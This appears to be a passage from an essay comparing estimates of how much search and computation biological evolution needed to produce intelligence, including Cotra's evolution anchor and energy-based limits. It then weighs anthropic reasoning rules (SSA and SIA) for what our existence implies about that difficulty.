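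In the large population, the mutation appears almost immediately, but the run ends before it can spread from one individual to half the population, which would take about 1,400 generations. In the small population, the first copy takes about a million generations to appear. Most new mutations die out by chance, so a copy that lasts may take 25 million generations to appear. It then spreads to half the population in about 700 generations, which leaves more than 900 million generations for later changes to build on it.

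Rare mutations appear sooner in a large population, and over a long period selection can build one change on another. Selection can also act on smaller advantages in a large population. Chance tends to swamp any advantage much smaller than one divided by the effective population size, so selection can hardly favour an improvement of 0.001% in a species with an effective size of 10,000.

The gap between the two ends of the 10^30 to 10^40 range comes mostly from population size. At the rates assumed in the earlier counts, the ocean's surface microbes have had about 8 × 10^10 generations and the nematodes about 2.5 × 10^9. That is a factor of about 30, while the microbes' population is tens of millions of times larger.

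That extra size probably added much less to the search than the exponent suggests. The microbes belong to many species, which search separately, as life on different planets would, and mostly can't combine their useful mutations. Hledík and colleagues also cite a proof that, without recombination, the information a population can maintain grows only with the logarithm of its size. By that rule, 10^28 microbes could maintain less than five times as much information as a million could. The rule is too strict for bacteria, because they exchange some genes.

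Our ancestry shows how few organisms a long search might need. The populations we descend from over the last 600 million years contained perhaps 10^15 to 10^19 individuals. If all of Baum's 80 million bits had accumulated in that time, the number of trials would have been close to n^2, trillions of times fewer than his n^4 requires. Some of those bits must be much older, and ours is one successful line among millions, so counting only our ancestors makes the search look smaller than it was. Even so, the organism count is a poor measure of search effort without the sizes of the interbreeding populations and the number of generations they had.

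## Converting the search into computation

Testing a chimpanzee in a computer simulation would take far more computation than testing a bacterium, so several authors measure search effort in computation instead of organisms. Their unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Estimates of the total for evolution range from about 10^37 to 10^60 FLOP, mostly because the authors disagree about what a computer would have to simulate.

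### Why testing costs more than generating

A program that imitates natural selection repeatedly generates candidates by varying earlier ones and scores each with a fitness function, a test of how well the candidate performs. Shulman and Bostrom point out that scoring candidates usually takes more computation than generating them. To score a candidate brain, the program probably has to simulate the brain while it develops, learns and acts.

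Generating a human genome by writing out 3 billion DNA letters, at one operation per letter, takes 3 × 10^9 FLOP. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates that the human brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Testing the genome by running a brain for its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds, therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP, hundreds of trillions of times as much. For a nematode with 100 million DNA letters, a ten-week life and Cotra's rate of 10^4 FLOP/s, testing takes only about 600 times as much computation as generating.

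Bacteria have no neurons, so a count of neural computation leaves them out. Up to 10^40 cells have lived, and if simulating each one took only ten operations, they would add up to 10^41 FLOP, as much as Cotra's total for all nervous systems. Leaving bacteria out makes sense only on Legg's view that the hard part of intelligence lies in nervous systems, which Baum would dispute.

### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

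Shulman and Bostrom start with the world's 10^19 insects. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee just under a million, but many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, the total would be 10^24, which they consider a high estimate. They multiply this by ten to allow for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, and get 10^25. Humans had less than a ten-millionth of these neurons before agriculture, when there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each.

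They then imagine replaying a billion years of evolution in one year. The computer has to simulate 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than real time, so it needs 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 times the FLOP/s required to simulate one neuron in real time. The FLOP/s required for one neuron depends on how detailed the model is.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year replay | Total FLOP |
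|---|---|---|---|
| Many neurons treated as one system | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartment, which divides each neuron into parts | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The third column runs from 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but Shulman and Bostrom give 10^31 to 10^44. Their upper figure agrees with their inputs, but their lower one is a thousand times too small. A total of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with only one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps they twice subtracted the three orders of magnitude for the models that need the least computation.

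Their conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough fits the corrected figure better than it fits 10^31. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16 FLOP/s, and they assumed that computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century would add 15 orders of magnitude and bring a computer to almost exactly 10^31 FLOP/s.

Their range is also a rate, so it can't be compared directly with other authors' totals. Multiplying it by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7, gives the totals in the last column of the table, 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP. A replay lasting ten years would need a tenth of the speed, so the total would be the same. Shulman and Bostrom later describe the same range as the number of neural computations in our evolutionary past, which makes it easy to mistake for a total.

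All ten orders of magnitude in the corrected range come from the choice of neuron model, since the animals and their brains are the same in every row. The last row therefore gives the computation needed for a very detailed simulation, which could be far more than the useful computation the brains did. A program that evolves intelligence might not need such detail, since much of what happens inside a neuron could matter only through the signals it sends.

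The biological inputs matter much less. If a typical insect has 3,000 neurons, the insect total falls by a factor of about 30. Nervous systems have also existed for less than a billion years. Correcting both inputs might lower the result by one or two orders of magnitude.

### The evolution anchor

Later writers have argued most over Cotra's estimate, the evolution anchor. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used six biological comparisons to forecast when people could afford the computation for transformative AI, meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that human designers search about as efficiently as natural selection, starting from something as primitive as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells.

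Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the amount of computing that animals did at any moment:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

The time comes from the split between animals and their nearest relatives, which she puts at about 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16, the nearest power of ten. The other two numbers are for nematodes. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so 10^4 FLOP/s is roughly one operation per synapse per second.

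She chose nematodes because the smallest animals seem to do about as much computing in total as those with the largest brains. All nematodes together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s, and seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24. But humans have been this numerous only very recently, while tiny animals have probably been abundant throughout the period, so she treats the nematode as the average animal.

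Cotra's estimate of 10^41 is close to 3 × 10^41, the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. They count about 30 times as many neurons as 10^21 nematodes have, and their least demanding model uses about a thirtieth as much computation per neuron. If each of their 10^25 neurons required as much computation as one of Cotra's nematode neurons, her formula would give 3 × 10^42.

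Cotra calls these animals our ancestors, though almost none of them were. The population sizes assumed earlier give a rough estimate for our own line. A million mammals alive at a time, each with a mouse's brain at about 10^12 FLOP/s, would have performed 6 × 10^33 FLOP in 200 million years. The earlier ancestors add very little if their nervous systems were like a nematode's. The total is then about 10^34 FLOP, seven orders of magnitude below the anchor. The earliest animals made up nearly all of the ancestral total in the organism count, but mammals account for nearly all of the computation because their brains are so much larger.

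*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* also considers replaying only part of evolution. It allows 10^35 to 10^39 FLOP for a million individuals over 100,000 generations, which it compares to the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, and 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP for a billion individuals over a million generations, which it compares to the evolution of mammals. Both ranges come to 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP per individual. Even the low end is far too much for a small mammal that lives a year or two, since 10^24 FLOP is Cotra's figure for a human brain over 32 years.

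Cotra acknowledges that the anchor is rough, and she spent less time on it than on any of her other comparisons. She thinks it may be too low because it omits the precursors of neurons, and because simulating the DNA of the earliest animals could take more computation than simulating their few nerve cells. She also thinks engineers could do better than evolution, for example by using smaller populations, but she did not lower the estimate to reflect this, which she called an "easy fudge" to make up for the omissions. Her probability distribution has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and is skewed toward lower values. She put the chance that transformative AI built with 2020 methods would need more computation than the anchor at about 10 per cent, and thought 25 per cent was also defensible.

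### Limits from energy

We can also put an upper limit on the total without knowing anything about animals. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, according to *Bits per joule*, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. The energy that reaches Earth therefore limits how much computing can have happened here.

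Ege Erdil's post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* (2022) uses this principle to argue for an upper limit of about 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, go through his steps. Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough for 10^47 erasures at 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of empty space. Erdil then makes four reductions:

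- Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, which takes off two orders of magnitude.
- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which takes off two or three.
- Real physical systems are much less efficient than the theoretical limit, which takes off four or five.
- Most of the energy does nothing for evolution, which takes off another two or three.

This leaves between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil uses 10^36, which comes to 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. His full range gives a total between 10^43 and 10^46.

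To get a tighter limit, Ahuja and Schmidt assumed that the average joule reaching Earth produces less computation than a joule used by a human. This is surely right, since much of the sunlight is reflected or just warms the air. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by the energy a human uses per FLOP. The upper limit is 6 × 10^40 FLOP based on the brain's energy consumption, or 2 × 10^40 based on everything a person eats. Their best guesses are lower, at about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37.

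These limits, which would make Cotra's 10^41 impossible, look much too low. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so if it performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the energy Earth receives in a billion years would be enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP. A limit of 6 × 10^40 would mean counting only about one joule in three million. Erdil's reductions for inefficiency and unused energy together come to a factor of at least a million, so Ahuja and Schmidt may have kept both. That would count inefficiency twice, because the brain's efficiency already accounts for it. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as an unpolished draft.

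Food gives a more useful limit than sunlight. The 200 billion tonnes of carbon that life fixes each year store roughly 8 × 10^21 joules. If life had captured that much every year for a billion years and spent all of it on tissue as efficient as the human brain, the total would be 4 × 10^44 FLOP, or 4 × 10^42 if nervous systems got one per cent of the energy. Cotra's nematodes would need about 2 × 10^11 watts, less than a thousandth of what life captures today, so her estimate is physically possible if their nerve cells are about as efficient as ours.

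These brain-based limits depend on how fast the brain computes, which nobody knows well. Estimates for the human brain run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, according to a review by Joe Carlsmith that Ahuja and Schmidt cite. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) instead puts the rate between 10^15 and 10^19 bits per second, a narrower range that still spans a factor of 10,000.

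### Whether the environment has to be simulated too

In the post *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), Nuño Sempere objects that Cotra counts only the computation done by animals' neurons. Sempere argues that neurons do nothing useful without something to respond to, so a replay of evolution also has to compute the world in which the animals live, just as a program that plays Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network.

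Sempere doesn't know how detailed that world would have to be. His low-end example is the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. His high-end example is a whole planet in as much detail as today's simulations of the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for the planet, using an older atmospheric simulation. Both are negligible compared with 10^41.

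But those figures cover only one computer, and Cotra's replay has 10^21 animals. If every animal needed its own Minecraft-sized computer, simulating the environment would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, tens of millions of times more than the brains. If the animals share one world, the amount of computation depends on its area. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so one such computer for every 25 square metres would take as much computation as the nervous systems, doubling the total. That seems generous for an animal the size of a dog, but it might be too coarse for nematodes, because millions of them can live under a single square metre of soil and each responds to conditions within a millimetre or so.

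Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, adds that the replay would need simulated bodies to connect the brains to the world and a way of representing all the kinds of brain that evolution could have tried. She expects the environment to take a significant share of the computation but gives no number.

The largest estimate comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the blogger meanderingmoose, who argues that a true upper limit has to include molecules because selection changes DNA. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the calculation as 10^10 people × 10^28 atoms per person × 10^6 for the rest of life and its surroundings × 10^16 seconds, at one FLOP per atom per second, giving 10^60 FLOP. They object that the factor of 10^6 is arbitrary and that one FLOP per atom per second is far too low, because atoms affect one another.

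Even a computer working at Landauer's limit, with 100 erasures per FLOP and all the energy Earth has received in a billion years, could perform only about 10^52 FLOP. So 10^60 FLOP must be an estimate of the computation needed to simulate Earth digitally, not of the computation that happened on Earth. A digital simulation can easily use more energy than the original. Erdil's limit, by contrast, applies to the computation living things could have done, and simulating them might take more.

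Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a search for intelligence needs a realistic world. AI programs already learn in simple games and abstract mathematics, and an environment designed to reward reasoning might work better than one that mostly rewards fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They also consider using the real world as the environment by putting simulated brains into robots, but important stages of evolution might then take millions of years. Their argument is plausible for an engineer who wants any route to intelligence, but it is less useful for estimating how much computation evolution's own search required, because that search took place in a world full of other evolving organisms.

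### How much of the search was wasted

All these totals include a great deal of trying that did little for intelligence. Besides the costs of larger brains, Shulman and Bostrom list several inefficiencies that an engineer could probably avoid:

- In very deadly environments, animals die before they can benefit from being able to learn. Weak selection for intelligence also delays later improvements that depend on earlier ones.
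- Populations get stuck where no small change helps. An engineer could notice this and change the test, or set a series of gradually harder ones.
- Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and each one costs another organism.
- Natural selection can't use similarities between mutations to predict which new ones are likely to help.

Cotra adds that luck strongly affects which animals survive, so each life is a noisy test of its genes. A designed test could measure the desired ability more directly. She also notes that food and space, rather than search efficiency, determine how many animals a habitat supports. The population is probably much larger than an efficient search would need, which agrees with MacKay's point that doubling a population mostly corrects the same defects twice.

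Nobody has a good way to add up these savings. Shulman and Bostrom say they could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. To get a sense of those numbers, we can start with their 10^25 neurons simulated for a billion years, subtract the savings, and work out how many 32-year human upbringings would fit in the computation that remains. The computation per neuron cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on the neuron model.

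If the search's computation were cut by 5 orders of magnitude, the computer could still run about 3 × 10^16 upbringings. A cut of 10 orders of magnitude would leave enough for 3 × 10^11, a few times the number of people ever born. A cut of 25 would leave enough to run a single human-sized brain for about four days. Cuts that large are believable only if a very short test is enough to identify a successful candidate, or if the program needs far less computation than a full brain simulation. If the search must raise even one human-sized brain for 32 years, its computation can be cut by at most about 21 orders of magnitude.

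Counting only our own ancestors would cut Cotra's total by seven orders of magnitude, but no engineer could rely on that reduction, because nobody knows before the search is over which of the millions of lineages will lead to intelligence.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives totals for Earth before any savings in computation and without correcting for observer selection. The most defensible figure for the computing that nervous systems did is about 10^41 FLOP, uncertain by at least two or three orders of magnitude either way. The much larger numbers mostly describe the computation needed for a detailed simulation.

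| Estimate | Main inputs | Total FLOP | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, recomputed | 10^25 neurons, a billion years, 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 | Bodies, environment, life without neurons |
| Cotra | 10^21 animals, 10^4 FLOP/s each, 10^16 seconds | 10^41 | The same, and most of the computing in larger brains |
| Our own line since the early animals | A million mammals with mouse-sized brains for 200 million years | about 10^34 | All lineages that did not lead to humans |
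| Erdil | All energy reaching Earth, Landauer's principle, four reductions | at most 10^45 | The extra cost of simulating a process instead of letting it happen |
| Food energy | Today's production for a billion years, at the human brain's efficiency | at most 4 × 10^44 | The same |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Energy reaching Earth, at the efficiency of a human brain or body | at most 6 × 10^40 (brain) or 2 × 10^40 (body) | The same, and probably too much of the energy |
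| Cotra's total plus a separate game world for each animal | 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s per animal | 5 × 10^48 | Any saving from sharing one world |
| meanderingmoose | One FLOP per atom per second | 10^60 | Interactions between atoms |

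## Why our own existence says little about how hard the search was, and which rule to reason by

All the totals so far, in organisms or in FLOP, come from the one planet where we know the search succeeded. How much we can infer from that success about p, the chance that a planet with life produces human-level intelligence, depends on how many planets there are and which of several competing rules of reasoning we accept.

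### Why success on Earth can't separate easy from hard

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, illustrates the problem with the example of a mousetrap. Wheat is disappearing from a barn, and the culprits could be mice or rats. The owner sets a mousetrap and catches a mouse. This is little evidence against rats, because a mousetrap would hardly ever catch a rat. Unless mice are very rare in the barn, he would have caught a mouse whichever animal was taking the wheat.

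Bayes' rule makes this exact. To compare theories A and B after seeing some evidence, we calculate

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true) / (chance of the evidence if B is true).

Both chances must take into account how we got the evidence. In the barn example, they are both close to 1, so the odds stay the same.

Carter applies this to the question of whether life is common or very rare on habitable planets. Our own planet is bound to have life on it, so finding life here doesn't favour either answer. He notes that the biologist Francis Crick had already rejected the inference that life must be common because it exists on Earth, which Crick proposed to call the "statistical fallacy". But if astronomers picked another habitable planet at random and found life there, that would be evidence that life is common.

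Shulman and Bostrom contrast Hard Intelligence, the one-in-10^1000 scenario, with Non-hard Intelligence. In the second, many small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life reach that level. Later summaries often use one planet in ten for the easy case, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) does. Using one in ten instead of "most" doesn't affect the argument, because every civilisation will see that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether p is 1/10 or 1/10^1000.

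According to Shulman and Bostrom, this effect could hide extraordinary luck at any stage that observers depend on, including the origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems and even the layout of the Solar System. Observers can exist without sonar, so finding it on Earth is evidence of how readily it evolves. If we start with even odds that sonar evolves on 1 per cent of planets like ours or on all of them, finding it here makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

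### How many planets there are for each success

If p is small, each success comes with a great many failures. On average there is one success for every 1/p planets with life, so Earth's count covers only a fraction p of the search effort per success. (The earlier figure of 0.69/p is the number of planets needed for an even chance of at least one success. The average is higher because runs of bad luck can be very long.)

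The table uses 10^40 cells and 10^41 FLOP for each planet, the upper estimate for all cells and Cotra's estimate for nervous systems.

| p | Planets with life per success | Cells per success | FLOP per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 10^41 | 10^42 |
| One in a million | 10^6 | 10^46 | 10^47 |
| 10^-22 | 10^22 | 10^62 | 10^63 |
| 10^-1000 | 10^1000 | 10^1040 | 10^1041 |

Planets where intelligence failed to evolve count as part of the search, even though they contributed nothing to our evolution, because anyone trying to produce intelligence by the same method would have to expect as many failures. Shulman and Bostrom therefore warn that if intelligence is hard to evolve, a programmer who tried to repeat evolution on a computer might have to simulate vast numbers of planets.

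The search might also last longer on planets where it fails than it did on Earth, because it would continue until the planet stopped being habitable. Earth has had life for about 3.5 billion years and may stay habitable for another billion, so the difference is only about 30 per cent.

### How a large universe removes the lower limit on p

The only reason the lottery reporter learned nothing from the winners is that both towns were sure to have some. Likewise, our existence is uninformative about how hard the search was only if the universe has enough planets to make intelligent life likely somewhere.

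Let N be the number of planets with life. If p is far below 1/N, the universe will probably contain no observers, so the existence of observers is strong evidence against such a low p. This makes 1/N a rough lower bound on p. The observable universe has about 10^22 stars. If nothing existed beyond it and every star had one planet with life, p could hardly be much lower than 10^-22.

But the observable universe is only the part whose light has had time to reach us. Most cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a brief period of exponential expansion, which explains why everything we can see is so uniform. Totani (2019), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, points out that inflation had to last a minimum time to produce this uniformity, and that it would be an odd coincidence if it had stopped almost exactly then. If it lasted twice as long as that minimum,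 the universe has 10^78 times the volume of the observable part and contains about 10^100 stars. If it lasted three times as long, there are about 10^178 stars.

Totani uses these numbers to explain how life could have started by chance. A strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, probably needs at least 40 letters before it can copy itself. Totani assumes that letters join the strand one at a time, at random. The chance of getting a strand of L letters then falls as 1/L! (one divided by L × (L − 1) × … × 1), and the chance that its letters are in one particular working order falls as 1/4^L. With his best guesses for the rest of the chemistry, we would expect the planets of a single star to produce a working strand of 21 letters, and the planets of the observable universe to produce one of 32. A working strand of 40 letters would take about 10^39 stars, or 10^17 observable universes.

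In a universe of 10^100 stars, life would still have started about 10^61 times. The inhabitants of those planets would see that life had started on theirs, and might well conclude that it starts easily. Totani thinks his chemical inputs could be wrong by more than ten orders of magnitude in total, but even that error would matter little next to 10^100. The larger uncertainties are whether RNA grew by random additions alone and how long inflation lasted, which nobody has measured.

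In this example, 10^61 planets have life, so the lower bound on p is about 10^-61. Hard Intelligence, which puts p at 10^-1000, would still not be credible. Inflation would have to have lasted about 14 times the minimum to make even one success likely at that value.

If the universe is infinite, our existence sets no lower limit on how likely observers were to evolve on any one planet. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, notes that most multiverse theories imply an infinite universe, and so does the standard Big Bang theory if space is open or flat. Koonin (2007), in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*, uses an infinite universe to explain how life could have begun. A cell copies its genes with proteins and makes those proteins by translating genes, so it is hard to see how either process started without the other. Koonin suggests that a primitive system that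 did both came together by chance, which would be practically impossible in the observable universe but happens infinitely often in an infinite one.

Eric Bapteste, one of the paper's reviewers, doubted that the problem needed such a drastic solution. He argued that natural selection can start with any population of imperfect copiers, and that translation could have evolved after copying. Koonin accepts that either a convincing step-by-step account or several independent origins of life within the observable universe would refute his proposal.

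Koonin also explains why an infinite universe doesn't make all explanations that rely on luck equally believable. If anything can arise by chance, entire animals could arise without evolution, but planets where they arose mostly through natural selection would be vastly more common. The same reasoning applies to intelligence. If one route to it has a chance of 10^-30 per planet and another 10^-300, both occur infinitely often in an infinite universe, but the first is 10^270 times as frequent. We should therefore assume only as much luck as the most likely route requires.

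### Two rules applied to a coin toss

We need a rule for reasoning about which observer we might be before we can draw conclusions about our own planet from a universe full of planets. The two leading rules are the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the actual observers in your reference class. Under SIA, you also favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist.

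Shulman and Bostrom compare them using a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows the set-up, but nobody can see the other rooms. You wake up in one of them and later learn that your room is one of the first ten.

If you use SSA with everyone in the rooms as your reference class, heads and tails are equally likely before you learn your room number, because everyone finds themselves in a room either way. All the people are in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 per cent are after tails. Learning that you are in one of those ten rooms multiplies the odds of heads by 100, which raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

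Under SIA, you start by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the number of people in your situation. There are a hundred times as many people after tails, so before you learn your room number, tails has a probability of 100/101. When you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the odds for heads go up by a factor of 100, as they did under SSA, so heads and tails are equally likely again.

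| Rule | Probability of heads before you learn the room number | Probability of heads after you learn it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The rules agree about how much the room number matters. They disagree about whether waking up in a room is already evidence for tails.

### What each rule says about p

For p, our existence corresponds to waking up in a room. Under SSA, with evolved observers as the reference class, every observer in the class lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however hard that was. So as long as the universe is large enough to contain some observers either way, our existence doesn't change the odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, whatever they were to begin with.

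Under SIA, the odds depend on how many observers like us each hypothesis predicts. If planets with life are equally numerous on both hypotheses, Non-hard Intelligence produces about 10^1000 times as many civilisations, so its odds rise by as much as that factor. This can outweigh almost any other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine biological evidence that makes Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard. Even then, someone who accepted SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

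One success is at least some evidence that success is easy under SIA, and also under SSA if the universe is small. Suppose p is either 1/10 or 1/1,000. Under SSA, we compare the two values by the chance that at least one planet succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^N, and under SIA by the average number of successes, N × p.

| Planets with life (N) | Chance of any success if p = 1/10 | Chance of any success if p = 1/1,000 | Odds for p = 1/10 multiplied by, under SSA | The same, under SIA |
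|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 65 | 100 |
| 1,000 | nearly 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 100 |
| 100,000 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 1 | 100 |

If Earth were the only planet with life, the rules would agree, and the objection would be right under both. With a thousand such planets, SSA leaves hardly any of the evidence, and with a hundred thousand it leaves none. The intuition behind the objection comes from ordinary cases, in which we choose something to test before we know the result, but we didn't choose Earth that way.

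The number of planets is uncertain, and our existence is evidence about that too. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Roger White argued that life in our universe is no evidence for other universes, just as a double six is no evidence that someone has been rolling dice all evening. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021) disagree. In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, they show that under all the leading approaches to self-locating evidence (evidence about where or who you are), life in our universe is evidence for a multiverse, at least in an idealised setting. They also prove two theorems that extend this result to any rule meeting a few reasonable conditions.

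The same thing happens with planets in our example. If p is 1/1,000, our existence multiplies the odds that the universe has 1,000 planets with life rather than one by 632 under SSA and by 1,000 under SIA. So if we start out unsure how big the universe is, a low p can remain plausible because N may be large. If we give equal chances to both values of p and to both sizes of universe, our existence raises the probability that p is 1/10 from 50 to only 63 per cent under SSA, but to 99 per cent under SIA.

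### The case for SIA, and what it costs

Many everyday cases work the way SIA does. In an example from Shulman's slides, a radio show tosses a coin, then phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is about a hundred times as likely as heads, because you were a hundred times as likely to get a call. Defenders of SIA think existing is like getting the call. Critics reply that the cases differ because people can notice that they weren't called, but nobody can notice that they don't exist.

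Shulman also mentions collective betting as a reason to accept SIA. If everyone in God's Coin Toss bets a dollar on tails at even odds before learning their room number, they lose ten dollars in total after heads and win a thousand after tails. Over many tosses, about 99 per cent of the individual bets on tails win, which matches the SIA probability. This may not settle what a single person should believe about a single toss, because the thousand winning bets all depend on the same coin.

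The best-known argument for SIA is that it avoids the Doomsday argument. Suppose about 100 billion people have been born so far, and the eventual total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, being this early is a thousand times as likely if the total is 200 billion, so we should expect humanity to end much sooner than other evidence suggests. SIA cancels this effect by giving the larger total a thousand times more weight at the start, because a thousand times as many people would exist.

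*Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that every rival to SIA has to accept the Doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions. Bostrom and Ćirković had earlier disagreed in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, where they reject SIA but think a developed theory of observation selection effects can still avoid the Doomsday argument.

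The main objection to SIA is that it justifies too much certainty on too little evidence. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, discusses the Presumptuous Philosopher, a thought experiment Bostrom uses against SIA. Physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe. One predicts about ten intelligent species and the other about ten trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them that the second theory is a trillion times as likely as the first. If an experiment then appears to refute the second theory, he concludes that the experimenters made a mistake or committed fraud, since the chance of either is far greater than one in a trillion.

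This problem gets worse if the universe might be infinite. If you give any nonzero probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that it does. The factor of 10^1000 is then no longer well defined, because there are infinitely many civilisations whether intelligence is easy or hard. To restore the factor, a defender of SIA needs a rule for comparing infinite populations, such as comparing the number of civilisations per galaxy.

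SIA also makes it hard to reject the Simulation Hypothesis, the idea that we live in a computer simulation run by an advanced civilisation. Suppose you give this one chance in a million, but simulated people like us would outnumber unsimulated ones by 10^15 to one if it were true. Under SIA, the odds become about a billion to one in favour. A single civilisation might be able to use most of a galaxy's resources for simulations. If so, a thousand civilisations in that galaxy would not produce many more observers like us than one would. SIA would then barely favour higher values of p over lower ones, once p is high enough for some civilisation to be using those resources.

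Two further facts limit how far SIA can push p upwards:

- **We appeared late.** Humans evolved about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved very quickly, there would be more civilisations in total but fewer with a history like ours.
- **The sky looks empty.** If civilisations were common and able to spread between stars, some would probably have settled Earth before we evolved, or at least become visible to us.

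The lack of visible alien civilisations is only weak evidence that intelligence rarely evolves, because someone who accepts SIA can explain it by barriers that come after intelligence. Someone might be 99.9 per cent sure that only one planet in 10^15 produces intelligence, and give the other 0.1 per cent to the possibility that one planet in 100 does but travel between stars is impossible. SIA multiplies the odds for the second view by 10^13, making it about ten billion times as likely as the first. The barrier might instead be that civilisations usually destroy themselves, so accepting SIA can give us reason to be more pessimistic about our future.

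Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but almost rules out Hard Intelligence. They understand why people object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from so little biological evidence.

### The case for SSA, and the choice of reference class

SSA was partly a response to a problem about evidence in very large universes. Somewhere in such a universe, a faulty instrument has probably given a convincing but wrong value for almost anything scientists measure. If we knew only that somebody had got a particular result, we could learn nothing from it, because somebody would have got that result whatever the true value was. Bostrom's answer is that we should reason as if we were random observers. Most observers aren't misled, so our own measurements are probably about right.

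SSA also leads to less confident conclusions than SIA about how hard intelligence is to evolve, so biological evidence can still change our estimate. Under SSA, the physicists in the Presumptuous Philosopher case can run their experiment and believe the result.

Its main weakness is that the answer depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. In God's Coin Toss, including everyone in the rooms gives heads a probability of 100/101. If the class includes only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability stays at 1/2.

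The effect on p can be far larger. If the reference class is human-level observers, our existence leaves the odds between Non-hard and Hard Intelligence unchanged. But if the class includes every animal with a nervous system, and planets with life have about the same number of such animals whether intelligence is hard or easy, then human-level observers are a tiny share of the class, and that share is roughly proportional to p. Finding that we are human-level observers then favours Non-hard over Hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, just as SIA does. Few people would count a nematode as an observer, but it's much harder to say whether chimpanzees or early hominids should count.

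The reference class can also be too narrow. If it contains only observers who have had exactly your experiences, then every member has seen the same evidence, and SSA gives no reason why that evidence should favour one theory of a large universe over another.

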